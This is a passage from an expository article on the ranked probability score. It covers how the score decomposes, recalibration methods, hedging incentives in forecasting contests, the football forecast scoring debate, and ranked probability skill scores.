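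Resolution measures how much the weather differed between the two kinds of day. After "dry" forecasts the observed cumulative frequencies were 0.6 and 0.9, compared with 0.4 and 0.7 over all days, and 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The "wet" days give 0.08 too. Higher resolution is better, so one subtracts it. Uncertainty depends only on the weather, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.45. The mean RPS is therefore

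$$\underbrace{0.10}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{0.08}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{0.45}_{\text{uncertainty}} = 0.47$$

A forecaster who knew only the climatology would have given probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 every day and scored 0.45. Our forecaster could tell drier days from wetter ones but still did slightly worse, because overconfidence raised the score by more than this skill lowered it.

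Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, shows that the terms are simply differences between the scores of three sets of forecasts:

| Forecasts | Mean RPS |
|---|---|
| As issued | 0.47 |
| Recalibrated (each forecast replaced by what happened after it) | 0.37 |
| Climatology | 0.45 |

Reliability is 0.47 − 0.37 and resolution is 0.45 − 0.37. If this forecaster's habits stayed the same, they could beat climatology in future by saying 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and making a similar correction on wet days. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out that statistical correction can always improve reliability in principle, but cannot improve resolution. Improving resolution would take better information about the weather.

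Bröcker proved that every strictly proper score splits into these three terms, and connected resolution to a definition of knowledge that does not depend on scores. By this definition, one forecaster is at least as well informed as another if they could imitate the other's record by adding random noise to their own forecasts. The first forecaster then also has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score.

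The size of the resolution term depends on the reference forecast. Siegert analysed 27 years of forecasts of European summer temperatures, which had a clear trend. The resolution was 0.079 °C against climatology but 0.043 °C against a simple forecast based on the previous summer's temperature, so the simple forecast accounted for nearly half the apparent knowledge.

### Recalibrating without arbitrary groups

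The rain example was easy because the forecaster repeated the same two forecasts. In 2005, Candille and Talagrand applied the same approach to the RPS and CRPS by grouping occasions with identical predictive distributions. But most modern forecasts never repeat exactly, so each group contains only one day, and the "recalibrated" forecast for that day gives 100% probability to whatever happened.

*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* illustrates the problem with rain forecasts for Frankfurt airport, made one day ahead from 52 model runs. The mean CRPS was 0.75. Candille and Talagrand's method attributes all of it to miscalibration, which would mean that recalibration could make the forecasts perfect.

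One can group similar forecasts, but the result then depends on the boundaries between groups. Siegert adds that if the forecasts within a group differ, Murphy's three terms no longer add up exactly to the score, although the score differences still do.

Isotonic regression determines the groups from the data. It assumes only that a higher forecast probability should not go with a lower chance of the event. Suppose a forecaster forecasts a dry day with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 on four occasions, and only the second and fourth are dry. The outcomes, coded as 0, 1, 0 and 1, drop from 1 to 0 between the second and third forecasts, which violates this assumption. The method merges those two forecasts and gives both their average outcome, 0.5. The recalibrated forecasts are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.

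*Decompositions* extends this to whole distributions, using the rule that a higher forecast must not lead to a lower distribution. This also works for the RPS, which is the CRPS of the category number. But some pairs of distributions cannot be ordered. Compared with the even cake forecast, the narrow one gives a lower probability of at most one order but a higher probability of at most three, so neither forecast is higher. If few pairs of forecasts can be ordered, the method again produces near-certainty for each day. When the conflicts occur only in the far tails, the paper cuts the tails off, which changes the mean score by less than a thousandth.

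For the Frankfurt forecasts, the isotonic method gives a miscalibration of 0.34. Applying isotonic regression separately at each threshold gives 0.16, and an older method designed for ensembles gives 0.08. The first figure is higher than the second because the isotonic method tests the whole distribution at once, which is a stricter test. Miscalibration figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same method.

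Like the potential CRPS, these methods can make recalibration look better than it is, because they correct and grade forecasts with the same outcomes. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* finds that the usual calculation overstates how good a score recalibration could achieve. Suppose the true cumulative probabilities on "dry" days were 0.6 and 0.9, and the forecaster forecast exactly those values. The observed frequencies would still differ from the forecast by chance. The expected reliability term would be (0.24 + 0.09)/n for n days, which is 0.007 for 50 days but 0.066 for five. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) recommends estimating the correction on separate data.

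Concentrating on reliability alone can also do harm. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, re-examined a method of recalibrating image classifiers that earlier authors had praised for its low calibration error. The method sorts probabilities into bins and replaces each one with the observed frequency in its bin. These are averages over seven classifiers for a set of images in ten classes, with the Brier score and miscalibration multiplied by 100:

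| Method | Brier score | Miscalibration | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 95.1% |
| Binning | 1.832 | 0.009 | 89.0% |
| Smoothed isotonic regression | 0.764 | 0.047 | 95.0% |

Binning nearly eliminated miscalibration but more than doubled the Brier score, because it erased distinctions that the classifiers had drawn correctly.

### Two wrong forecasts

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but real forecasters are all somewhat wrong, and different proper scores can rank their forecasts differently. Suppose again that one, two, three, four and five cake orders are equally likely. One baker forecasts probabilities of 0, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which moves the full 0.2 from one order to two. Another forecasts 0.05, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.35, which moves only 0.15, but from one order to five.

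| Expected score | True distribution | First baker | Second baker |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Brier score | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.845 |
| Logarithmic score | 1.61 | Infinite | 1.77 |

The RPS prefers the first baker, whose error crosses only one boundary. The Brier and logarithmic scores prefer the second. All three are strictly proper, so propriety can't settle which ranking to use. (The dispute over football forecasts is about this choice.)

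Some familiar measures of distance from the truth have no matching proper score, according to a 1985 result by Nau that Gneiting and Raftery cite. For continuous quantities, for example, no proper score always ranks forecasts by the total absolute difference between their probability densities and the true density.

### When only first place counts

Organisers can undo the score's propriety by converting scores into skill scores or by giving a prize only to the winner. Suppose two bakers enter a one-week contest to forecast cake orders, and the lower RPS wins. Both believe that every number of orders from one to five is equally likely. If both report this, they tie. If one instead moves a probability of 0.1 from five orders to four, P_4 rises from 0.8 to 0.9, which reduces the gap at that boundary unless five orders arrive. This baker's expected RPS worsens from 0.80 to 0.81, but their chance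 of winning outright is now 80%.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first forecaster wins only if the event does not happen, which that forecaster thinks has a 20% chance. By reporting more than 0.9, the first forecaster would win whenever the event happens, which that forecaster thinks has an 80% chance.

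Contestants do think this way. Witkowski and colleagues quote Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to forecast US college basketball games on the data science platform Kaggle. Landgraf modelled both the games and the other competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. Contests that use the RPS have similar incentives. *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) describes a contest with $300,000 in prizes, some for the best RPS. The organisers of another contest, described in *Learning to forecast* (2022), acknowledged that competition incentives are complex and settled for a pragmatic ranking by average scores.

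Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that the problem can persist even when a contest covers many events, contrary to a common assumption. In their example, one expert knows the true probability of every event, while the other contestants know nothing and always say 0.5. Suppose the likelier result of each event has a probability of 0.9. Under the Brier score, an honest expert beats the others if the likelier result occurs in more than 70% of events. If the expert says 0.7 instead, anything above 60% is enough. The expert's expected score gets worse, from 0.09 to 0.13, but their chance of winning rises. Monroe and colleagues compare this to a sports team that slows the game down to protect a lead. Contestants who are behind have the opposite incentive, to take long shots.

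Hedging helps only slightly in this example. With 32 events, an honest expert would already win more than 99.9% of the time, so hedging could raise that by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants will be roughly honest if both have a chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's ability and about the events.

Paying forecasters according to their scores would restore the incentive to be honest, but a single large prize attracts more attention and is easier to administer. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a single winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it involves some chance. They propose a lottery in which better scores give better odds. With two forecasters, each could start with a 50% chance of winning, and the one with the better Brier score would gain half the difference between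 their scores, while the other would lose the same amount. If the forecasters say 0.8 and 0.9 and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.04 and 0.01, and their chances of winning are 48.5% and 51.5%. Exaggerating no longer helps a forecaster, but in this example the one with the worse score wins almost half the time. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a separate lottery for each event and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning then approaches 100% as the number of events grows, though honesty is sure to be the best strategy only if contestants believe that the events are unrelated.

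## Should probability placed near the outcome earn credit?

The RPS, the Brier score and the logarithmic score are all proper, so choosing between them requires another criterion. Two possible criteria conflict. A score is sensitive to distance if it penalises probability more the further it lies from the outcome, and local if it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. The RPS is sensitive to distance, the logarithmic score is local, and the Brier score is neither. Researchers who forecast football matches have argued over which property matters.

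### Five football matches

In *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules* (2012), Constantinou and Fenton argued that football results are ordered from home win to draw to away win. If the home team leads by one goal, the away team needs one goal for a draw and two for a win, so a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win. Closeness doesn't matter in a lottery, where a ticket with 9 is worth no more than a ticket with 49 if the winning number is 10. They reviewed nine earlier studies that had graded football forecasts with a scoring rule and found that all of them had ignored the order.

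They then invented five matches, each with two forecasts, α and β, and argued that α was better every time. They used the normalised RPS, which for three outcomes is half the plain sum, as do the figures below. Each forecast lists the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win, in that order, and α's score is given first.

| Match | Result | α | β | RPS | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
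|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Home win | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0 / 0.005 | 0 / 0.02 | 0 / 0.11 |
| 2 | Home win | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.025 / 0.156 | 0.06 / 0.375 | 0.22 / 0.69 |
| 3 | Draw | 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.123 / 0.185 | 0.735 / 0.86 | 1.20 / 1.20 |
| 4 | Home win | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.085 / 0.125 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| 5 | Home win | 0.5, 0.45, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.10, 0.35 | 0.126 / 0.163 | 0.455 / 0.335 | 0.69 / 0.60 |

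In match 1, α gave the actual result a probability of 1, and in match 2 it gave the result a higher probability than β did. In match 3, both forecasts gave the draw 0.3, but β strongly favoured a home win. Only the RPS ranks α above β in all five matches.

Match 4 isolates the effect of order. After a home win, the cumulative outcome is 1 at both boundaries. Forecast α has cumulative probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, so its RPS is (0.4² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.085. Forecast β has 0.6 and 0.7, which gives (0.4² + 0.3²)/2 = 0.125. The Brier score is the same for both forecasts because it adds the same three squares (0.16, 0.09 and 0.01), and the logarithmic score is the same because it uses only the 0.6.

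Constantinou and Fenton call match 5 the most controversial, because β gave the actual result a higher probability than α did. They defend α with the example of a gambler who is confident that the home team will not lose and wants a bet that pays out on a home win or a draw. Forecast α puts the chance of an away win at 5%, and β puts it at 35%.

With only three outcomes, the credit for nearness takes a simple form. The gap at the upper boundary is the same size as the error in the probability of an away win, so

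$$\text{plain RPS} = (p_{\text{home}} - o_{\text{home}})^2 + (p_{\text{away}} - o_{\text{away}})^2$$

This is the Brier score without its term for the draw. In match 4, the 0.3 that α placed on a draw adds 0.09 to its Brier score and nothing to its RPS. Choosing the RPS over the Brier score in football therefore means deciding that the forecast of a draw should not be scored separately.

### What a single result can show

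Edward Wheatcroft of the London School of Economics replied in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches* (preprint 2019, published 2021). Wheatcroft's main objection is that a single result cannot show which of two forecasts was better. If β's probabilities for match 1 were right, the home team would win 90% of such matches and draw the other 10%. Forecast α would look better after every home win, but its average RPS would be 0.050, worse than β's 0.045. Wheatcroft calculated expected scores for many randomly chosen sets of true probabilities, and found that which forecast in each pair scored better depended on the true probabilities as well as on the scoring rule.

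*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes a related mistake in public debate, where people tend to judge forecasters by how they did when something extreme happened. The paper warns that this can discredit skilful forecasters, because the theory of forecast evaluation does not allow selecting cases by their outcome. Similarly, a forecaster who always predicts a home win with certainty would come first in any comparison limited to home wins.

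The objection is sound, so the five matches are not evidence for the RPS. But the objection doesn't show that the RPS is wrong, because the RPS is strictly proper and the true probabilities would score best over a long enough series of matches.

Wheatcroft also makes a more specific criticism, using a version of match 5 with slightly different probabilities: 0.57, 0.33 and 0.10 for α, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for β. Suppose the home team is certain to win. Forecast α then has an RPS of 0.0975 and β has 0.1000, so α scores better although it gave less probability to the only possible result. Wheatcroft finds this counterintuitive, because α's advantage comes from putting probability on a draw that can't happen.

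But β put more probability on an away win, which can't happen either. Forecast β is closer on whether the home team will win (0.60 against 0.57), and α is closer on whether it will avoid defeat (0.90 against 0.80). The RPS gives these two questions equal weight, and α scores better because its advantage on the second slightly outweighs its disadvantage on the first. If α moved only 0.03 from the draw to an away win, its RPS would rise to 0.1009 and β would be ahead. Wheatcroft concludes that being "indicative of a home win", in Constantinou and Fenton's phrase, is a somewhat arbitrary quality.

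Wheatcroft recommends that a gambler who wants to bet on the home team avoiding defeat add the probabilities of a home win and a draw, then score the resulting yes-or-no forecasts separately. A forecasting system might be poor at telling home wins from draws but good at estimating the chance of an away win. This is good advice for a gambler who knows which bets to make. But a newspaper that publishes forecasts for thousands of readers doesn't know which question each of them will ask, so it has more reason to want a score that covers several.

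### Two simulations

Wheatcroft tested how quickly each score can identify a perfect forecaster, rather than judging the scores by single results. The first simulation used the five pairs of forecasts. For each match, the computer picked α or β with equal probability and drew a result from that forecast. A "perfect" system always issued the forecast that generated the result, and an "imperfect" system always issued the other one. Wheatcroft counted how often each score gave the perfect system the better average over n matches.

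The logarithmic score did best overall. It was slightly ahead for match 2, ahead for match 3 once n exceeded three, and ahead for match 5 at almost every n. The RPS and the Brier score did about equally well in these three cases. In match 1, a single draw gives the imperfect system an infinite logarithmic score, because α assigned a draw zero probability. Under the RPS, the imperfect system can recover from a draw. It loses as much ground to the perfect system on each draw as it gains on 19 home wins, to which the perfect system assigned a probability of 0.9. The RPS can therefore still choose the imperfect system after a draw if the series has more than 20 matches. The same is true of the Brier score.

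The RPS did clearly worse than both other scores in match 4. In Wheatcroft's version, α is 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, and β is 0.6, 0.15 and 0.25. Both give a home win the same probability, so a home win is no evidence about which is right. The logarithmic and Brier scores each rate α and β equally after a home win, so only draws and away wins affect the comparison. The RPS instead shifts by 0.02 in α's favour after every home win, and by 0.08 in β's favour after every away win. These shifts balance out in the long run, but until then they add noise. To be equally reliable, the RPS needs about 1.6 times as many matches as either of the others. After 100 matches it would pick the perfect system about 90% of the time, compared with about 94% for the other two.

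So the credit for nearness that Constantinou and Fenton wanted in match 4 is exactly what makes the RPS slower here.

The second simulation was more realistic. Wheatcroft took bookmakers' odds for 39,343 English matches and converted them to probabilities by inverting the odds and dividing each inverse by the sum of the inverses. For example, odds of 2.0, 3.5 and 4.0 become 0.48, 0.28 and 0.24. The computer picked one match, treated its probabilities as the truth and drew a result from them. For the imperfect forecast, it picked another match whose probabilities differed from the first's by less than a set limit, averaged across the three outcomes. Wheatcroft used limits of 0.01, 0.025, 0.05 and 0.1. Forecasts of 0.45, 0.28 and 0.27 and of 0.46, 0.28 and 0.26 differ by an average of 0.007, so they would meet the strictest limit.

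| Limit on the difference | Logarithmic score | Brier score and RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.025 | Best | Brier score better than RPS |
| 0.05 and 0.1 | Usually significantly better than both | No significant difference in general |

Under the two strictest limits, the scores differed most over long series of matches. Wheatcroft "strongly" recommends the logarithmic score for football.

### The logarithmic score's built-in advantage

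The logarithmic score succeeds in these simulations because of how Wheatcroft designed them. A system's logarithmic scores add up to minus the logarithm of its likelihood, the probability it assigned to the whole series of results. If one of two systems is perfect, and each was equally likely to be the perfect one, then by Bayes' rule the odds between them equal the ratio of their likelihoods. The system with the lower total score is therefore more probably the perfect one, and no other method of choosing can be right more often. The first simulation meets these conditions exactly, and the second nearly does, because its true and false forecasts come from the same pool of matches.

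Suppose that forecasts α and β from Constantinou and Fenton's match 4 apply to each of 20 matches, which end in 15 home wins, 2 draws and 3 away wins. These are the average scores:

| Score | α (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | β (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| RPS | 0.170 | 0.180 |
| Brier score | 0.470 | 0.450 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.849 | 0.794 |

The home wins are equally likely under both forecasts. Each draw triples the odds of α against β, and each away win cuts them to a third. There is one more away win than draws, so the odds are three to one in favour of β. If one of the forecasts must be true, it is probably β, but α has the better RPS.

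Real forecasters are never perfect, though. Suppose instead that thousands of matches had ended in 75% home wins, 10% draws and 15% away wins. Neither forecast matches these proportions, and likelihood no longer settles which is better. Both underestimate home wins by 0.15. Forecast β is exactly right about draws but overestimates away wins by 0.15, while α overestimates draws by 0.20 and underestimates away wins by only 0.05. β is therefore more useful to someone who bets on draws, and α to someone who wants to know whether the home team will avoid defeat.

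Wheatcroft accepts that all real comparisons are between imperfect forecasts and leaves the question of which to prefer for future work. The preprint defends the simulations on the grounds that a score which uses data inefficiently when one forecaster is perfect may also do so when none is. This argument has some force when both forecasters are very close to the truth. It is weaker when they make large and different errors, because the scores can then favour different forecasters no matter how much data is available.

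Differences in the logarithmic score also have a clear meaning, an advantage that does not depend on the simulations. Wheatcroft uses logarithms to base 2, which measure information in bits. In the 20 matches above, β's average was better by 0.079 bits, and 2 to the power of 0.079 is 1.06, so β typically gave the actual results 6% more probability than α did. A difference of 0.01 in the RPS cannot be converted into a ratio of probabilities in this way.

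### The case for looking only at what happened

Wheatcroft argues for locality, the principle that a score should depend only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. We learn almost nothing from a home win about how likely a draw or an away win had been, so we have no basis for rewarding or punishing the probabilities given to them. People who gave the home win a higher probability were better prepared for it.

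The statistician José Bernardo had defended locality four decades earlier in *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979), a paper on designing experiments. Some statisticians held that a scientist should choose the experiment with the greatest expected usefulness, others the one that should yield the most information. Bernardo showed that maximising information is a special case of maximising usefulness if the scientist's task is to report a probability distribution and the way the report is valued meets a reasonable condition. Wheatcroft quotes Bernardo's view that in judging a scientist's conclusions, one should consider "only the probability he attaches to a small interval containing the true value".

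The argument applies best to reports written without a particular use in mind. A later blog post, also called *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, finds Bernardo's case compelling for scientists who can't say in advance what their results will be worth. A baker can say what 10 missing loaves will cost, and that 20 will cost more, so the argument applies less well to a baker's forecast.

Anyone who insists on locality has to use the logarithmic score when there are three or more outcomes. Suppose that a score is some function f of the probability given to the outcome. A forecaster who believes probabilities q_1 to q_K and reports p_1 to p_K expects to score

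$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k f(p_k)$$

If the honest report is optimal, moving a tiny amount of probability from one category to another must leave this sum unchanged. That requires q f′(q) to have the same value for every category. With three or more categories, any two can have any probabilities that add up to less than 1, so q f′(q) must be the same constant for every q. Therefore f must be a multiple of the logarithm, plus a constant.

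The dispute over locality does not arise for yes-or-no forecasts. With two categories, one probability determines the other, so the Brier score, (1 − p)², also depends only on p, the probability given to the outcome. The RPS and the Brier score are the same in this case.

For continuous quantities, Bröcker and Smith likewise find effectively only one proper local score. Parry, Dawid and Lauritzen (2012), in *Proper Local Scoring Rules*, relax the definition of local so that a score may also use the slope and curvature of the probability density at the observed value. This admits a large class of further scores, which depend on the density in the immediate neighbourhood of the outcome but still give no credit for probability some distance away.

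### The case for distance

*Sensitivity to Distance and Baseline Distributions in Forecast Evaluation* (Jose, Nau and Winkler, 2009), by contrast, supports giving credit for probability placed near the outcome. It extends two large families of strictly proper scores to make them sensitive to distance, and according to Wheatcroft it recommends such scores for football too. Murphy and Staël von Holstein had made similar recommendations for ordered outcomes in 1970.

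Their work shows that the RPS isn't the only score sensitive to distance. The ranked logarithmic score, which adds up a logarithmic score for each boundary, is another. In match 4, α scores −ln 0.6 − ln 0.9 = 0.62 and β scores −ln 0.6 − ln 0.7 = 0.87, so it also favours α. Unlike the RPS, it would give an infinite score to a forecaster who wrongly ruled out an away win. Wheatcroft's simulations compared only three scores, so the RPS's results there can't be attributed to sensitivity to distance in general.

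The strongest reason to give credit for probability placed near the outcome is that the consequences of an error often grow with its size. This is clearly true of loaves and rainfall. It is less clear for a bet on a home win, which loses the same stake whether the match ends in a draw or a heavy defeat. Final positions in a tournament have a more useful order than the results of a single match. If a team forecast to finish second wins, the forecast was nearly right. *Evaluating one-shot tournament predictions* (Ekstrøm, Van Eetvelde and colleagues, 2021) adapts the RPS to give credit for such forecasts.

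### A preference for symmetry

Distance can't explain the result of match 3. The match ended in a draw, and both forecasts put 0.7 on outcomes one step away. The distance formula shows where the difference comes from. All figures are normalised, and the last two rows are a separate example that also has the middle category as its outcome:

| Forecast | Expected distance | Credit for spread | RPS |
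|---|---|---|---|
| Match 3, α: 0.35, 0.3, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.2275 | 0.1225 |
| Match 3, β: 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.1650 | 0.1850 |
| Symmetric: 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.2100 | 0.0900 |
| Lopsided: 0.45, 0.5, 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.1475 | 0.1025 |

All of α's advantage in match 3 comes from the credit for spread. If a forecaster puts probability a in the category just below the outcome and b in the category just above it, the plain RPS is a² + b². For a given a + b, this is smallest when a and b are equal.

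The last two rows come from *Performance Metrics for Probabilistic Ordinal Classifiers* (Galdran, 2023), a paper on programs that grade medical images by disease severity. The lopsided forecast has the worse RPS, even though it gave the correct grade a higher probability (0.5 against 0.4) and was closer to that grade on average. Galdran calls this a hidden preference for symmetric predictions and sees no reason for it unless one already knows that symmetry is desirable. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) repeats the criticism.

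The example has the same weakness as the five football matches, because it fixes the outcome and then compares forecasts. The lopsided forecast gave the lowest grade nearly as much probability as the middle one, so it would have scored far better than the symmetric forecast on a patient with the lowest grade, 0.15 against 0.29. The preference for symmetry appears only when the outcome is in the middle. If the lopsided forecast's probabilities are correct, it averages a better score over many patients, 0.1475 against 0.19 for the symmetric forecast.

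### Galdran's alternative

Galdran proposes to remove the preference with a "squared absolute" RPS. It takes the absolute gap at each boundary instead of the squared gap, averages these over the boundaries and squares the result:

$$\text{squared absolute RPS} = \left(\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}|P_k - O_k|\right)^2$$

This matches Galdran's worked example. The paper's general formula divides by K−1 after squaring, which affects only the scale. The symmetric forecast scores 0.30² = 0.09 and the lopsided one 0.25² = 0.0625, so they now rank as Galdran wanted. The penalty for a confident mistake also grows with the square of the distance, as it does in the measures researchers normally use for grading medical images.

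The numbers 0.30 and 0.25 are the expected distances from the table above. This is no coincidence, because the absolute gaps always add up to the expected distance between forecast and outcome. Galdran's variant is therefore the square of the expected distance, without any credit for spread, and the credit is what keeps forecasters from claiming false certainty. Suppose that three grades are equally likely:

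| Forecast | Lowest grade occurs | Middle grade occurs | Highest grade occurs | Average of Galdran's variant | Average RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.250 | 0.111 | 0.250 | 0.204 | 0.222 |
| Certain of the middle grade | 0.250 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.167 | 0.333 |

The first three columns of scores show Galdran's variant. When a program has no information about a patient, it gets a better average score by putting all its probability on the middle grade than by reporting its uncertainty. The variant is therefore not proper, although Galdran lists it among the proper scoring rules. Galdran calls the Brier score proper because it is never negative and falls to zero when the forecast matches the outcome. The expected distance also meets both conditions, so they aren't enough to show that a score is proper. Lane's review presents the variant as a remedy for the RPS's faults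 without discussing whether it is proper.

Galdran also compared the scores on real images. A neural network graded heart scans into three stages of a valve disease and retinal photographs into five stages of diabetic eye disease. Galdran sorted the network's predictions by each score in turn, discarded the worst ones step by step, and measured how well the network's most probable grades agreed with the true grades for the images that remained. A higher figure means that agreement improved faster:

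| Score used for sorting | Heart scans | Retinal photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 13.46 | 17.36 |
| Logarithmic score | 13.56 | 17.44 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 17.81 |
| Galdran's variant | 14.95 | 17.86 |

The two scores that are sensitive to distance did better, but the design favoured them. The measure of agreement penalises each mistake by the square of its distance, so discarding the most distant mistakes was bound to raise it quickly. Wheatcroft's simulations favoured the logarithmic score in a similar way. Galdran's result still shows that the RPS is good at finding the most serious errors. The retinal photograph with the worst RPS was of a healthy eye that the network had placed mostly in the most severe stage, whereas the one with the worst logarithmic score was of a healthy eye placed in the next stage up.

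The variant is improper, which may not matter much for sorting errors after the fact. It does matter for choosing between models or training them, because the variant would reward overconfidence in a setting where a doctor relies on the probabilities.

A safer way to make large misses count for more is to raise every distance in the distance formula to the same power. Gneiting and Raftery showed that the formula stays strictly proper as long as that power is above 0 and below 2. With a power of 1.5, a confident miss by two grades receives 2.8 times the penalty of a miss by one, compared with twice the penalty under the RPS. If three grades are equally likely, the honest forecast then has an average penalty of 0.54, and a forecast that is certain of the middle grade has one of 0.67, before any normalisation. This score would still rank Galdran's symmetric forecast ahead of the lopsided one,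 because it keeps the credit for spread.

### Categories that form a circle

Sensitivity to distance helps only if the numbering of the categories reflects how far apart they are. The AI Weather Quest, ECMWF's forecasting competition, uses the RPS to grade forecasts of temperature, air pressure and rainfall, but not of the Madden-Julian Oscillation. The oscillation is a large region of cloud and rain that travels eastwards around the tropics over one to two months. Meteorologists divide its cycle into eight numbered phases and add an inactive state for when it is weak.

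The phases form a circle, so phase 8 is next to phase 1. If phase 8 occurs, a forecaster who was certain of phase 1 missed by only one step, but the plain RPS for the eight phases would be 7, the worst possible score. A forecaster who was certain of phase 4, on the opposite side of the circle, would score 4. Starting the numbering at any other phase would change the first score to 1 and leave the second at 4. The inactive state has no natural place in the sequence.

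ECMWF's *Evaluation System* explains that neighbouring phases may be similar but do not form a ranked set, particularly with the inactive state included. The competition therefore grades these forecasts by Brier skill, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of climatology. This avoids false distances between phases but also ignores real ones, so a forecaster who misses by one phase scores no better than one who misses by four. The score that Hilfiker and colleagues constructed for networks could account for both the circular order of the phases and the inactive state, but someone would first have to decide which phases to link to the inactive state.

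## When does a difference in scores show a difference in skill?

A mean RPS of 0.40 can be excellent, mediocre or terrible, depending on the number of categories and how often each occurs. Suppose a forecaster divides weekly rainfall into three categories that were equally common in the past and gives each a probability of one third every week. This takes no skill and scores 0.44 on average in the long run, so 0.40 is only slightly better. With five equally common categories, giving each an equal probability scores 0.80, twice as high as 0.40. In a desert where 95% of weeks are dry, 4% have light rain and 1% have heavy rain, forecasting those probabilities every week scores 0.057, so 0.40 would be terrible.

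### Measuring against a reference

The ranked probability skill score (RPSS) compares a forecaster's mean RPS with that of a reference forecast for the same events:

$$\text{RPSS} = 1 - \frac{\overline{\text{RPS}}}{\overline{\text{RPS}}_{\text{ref}}}$$

The usual reference is climatology, the long-run frequency of each category. Perfect forecasts score 1, forecasts no better than the reference score 0, and worse ones score below 0. The overconfident forecaster who alternated between "dry" and "wet" forecasts had a mean RPS of 0.47, against 0.45 for climatology, so the RPSS was 1 − 0.47/0.45 = −0.04. Recalibration would have lowered the mean RPS to 0.37 and raised the RPSS to 0.18. (Dividing every RPS by K−1 makes no difference here, because the divisor cancels.)

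Forecasters usually cannot achieve an RPSS of 1. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* (Wheatcroft, 2019) criticises skill scores for measuring progress towards a perfect point forecast, which no one can make from imperfect observations. Suppose that the true probabilities of low, middle and high rainfall are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in half of all weeks, and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 in the other half. A forecaster who always knew these probabilities would have a mean RPS of 0.33, against 0.455 for climatology. The RPSS would be only 0.27, although nobody could improve on these forecasts without better information about the weather.

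### One ratio or an average of ratios?

The bars in the formula stand for averages over all the forecasts, taken before dividing. *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”* (Tippett, 2008) and *Distillation and Interpretability of Ensemble Forecasts of ENSO Phase using Entropic Learning* (2026), a paper on El Niño forecasts, both define the RPSS this way. Another method is to calculate an RPSS for each forecast and average the results. A forecasting contest did this until participants objected in a discussion on RenkuLab, a platform for sharing data and code. They argued that unlikely events must happen sometimes, and that a few very negative values would then dominate the average.

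The average of ratios also rewards dishonest forecasts. With three equally likely categories, climatology has an RPS of 0.222 when the middle category occurs and 0.556 when either of the others does. Dividing by these numbers makes a middle outcome count 2.5 times as much. A forecaster who knows nothing beyond climatology can exploit this by reporting 0.22, 0.56 and 0.22:

| | Low | Middle | High | Average |
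|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPS of climatology | 0.556 | 0.222 | 0.556 | 0.444 |
| RPS of the dishonest forecast | 0.654 | 0.099 | 0.654 | 0.469 |
| RPSS for each outcome | −0.18 | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The average of the separate RPSS values is 0.07, which looks like skill. Dividing the forecast's average RPS by climatology's average RPS instead gives an RPSS of 1 − 0.469/0.444 = −0.06, which correctly shows that the dishonest forecast is worse than climatology. Separate RPSS values can also penalize a larger miss less than a smaller one. A forecaster who is certain of the low category gets −3.5 if the middle category occurs but only −2.6 if the high category does.

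ECMWF uses one ratio for each competitive period of its AI Weather Quest. It sums the scores over all dates and places, weighting each place by its area, and then divides. The overall ranking still averages the RPSS values for temperature, pressure and rainfall, which have no common scale.

Pooling scores from places with different climates can exaggerate skill. Suppose it rains on 80% of days in one town and 20% in another, and a forecaster always gives each town's frequency as the chance of rain. The forecaster's mean RPS for rain or no rain is 0.16. A reference forecast of 50%, the frequency for both towns together, scores 0.25, so the forecaster gets an RPSS of 0.36 without knowing anything about any particular day. If the reference is each town's own climatology, the RPSS is 0.

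Tippett, Ranganathan and colleagues (2017) faced this problem with forecasts of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, in *Assessing probabilistic predictions of ENSO phase and intensity*. Their categories have fixed temperature boundaries, so the chance of neutral conditions ranges from about 20% in winter to nearly 60% in spring. They therefore calculated skill separately for each calendar month.

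### How a skill score can lose propriety

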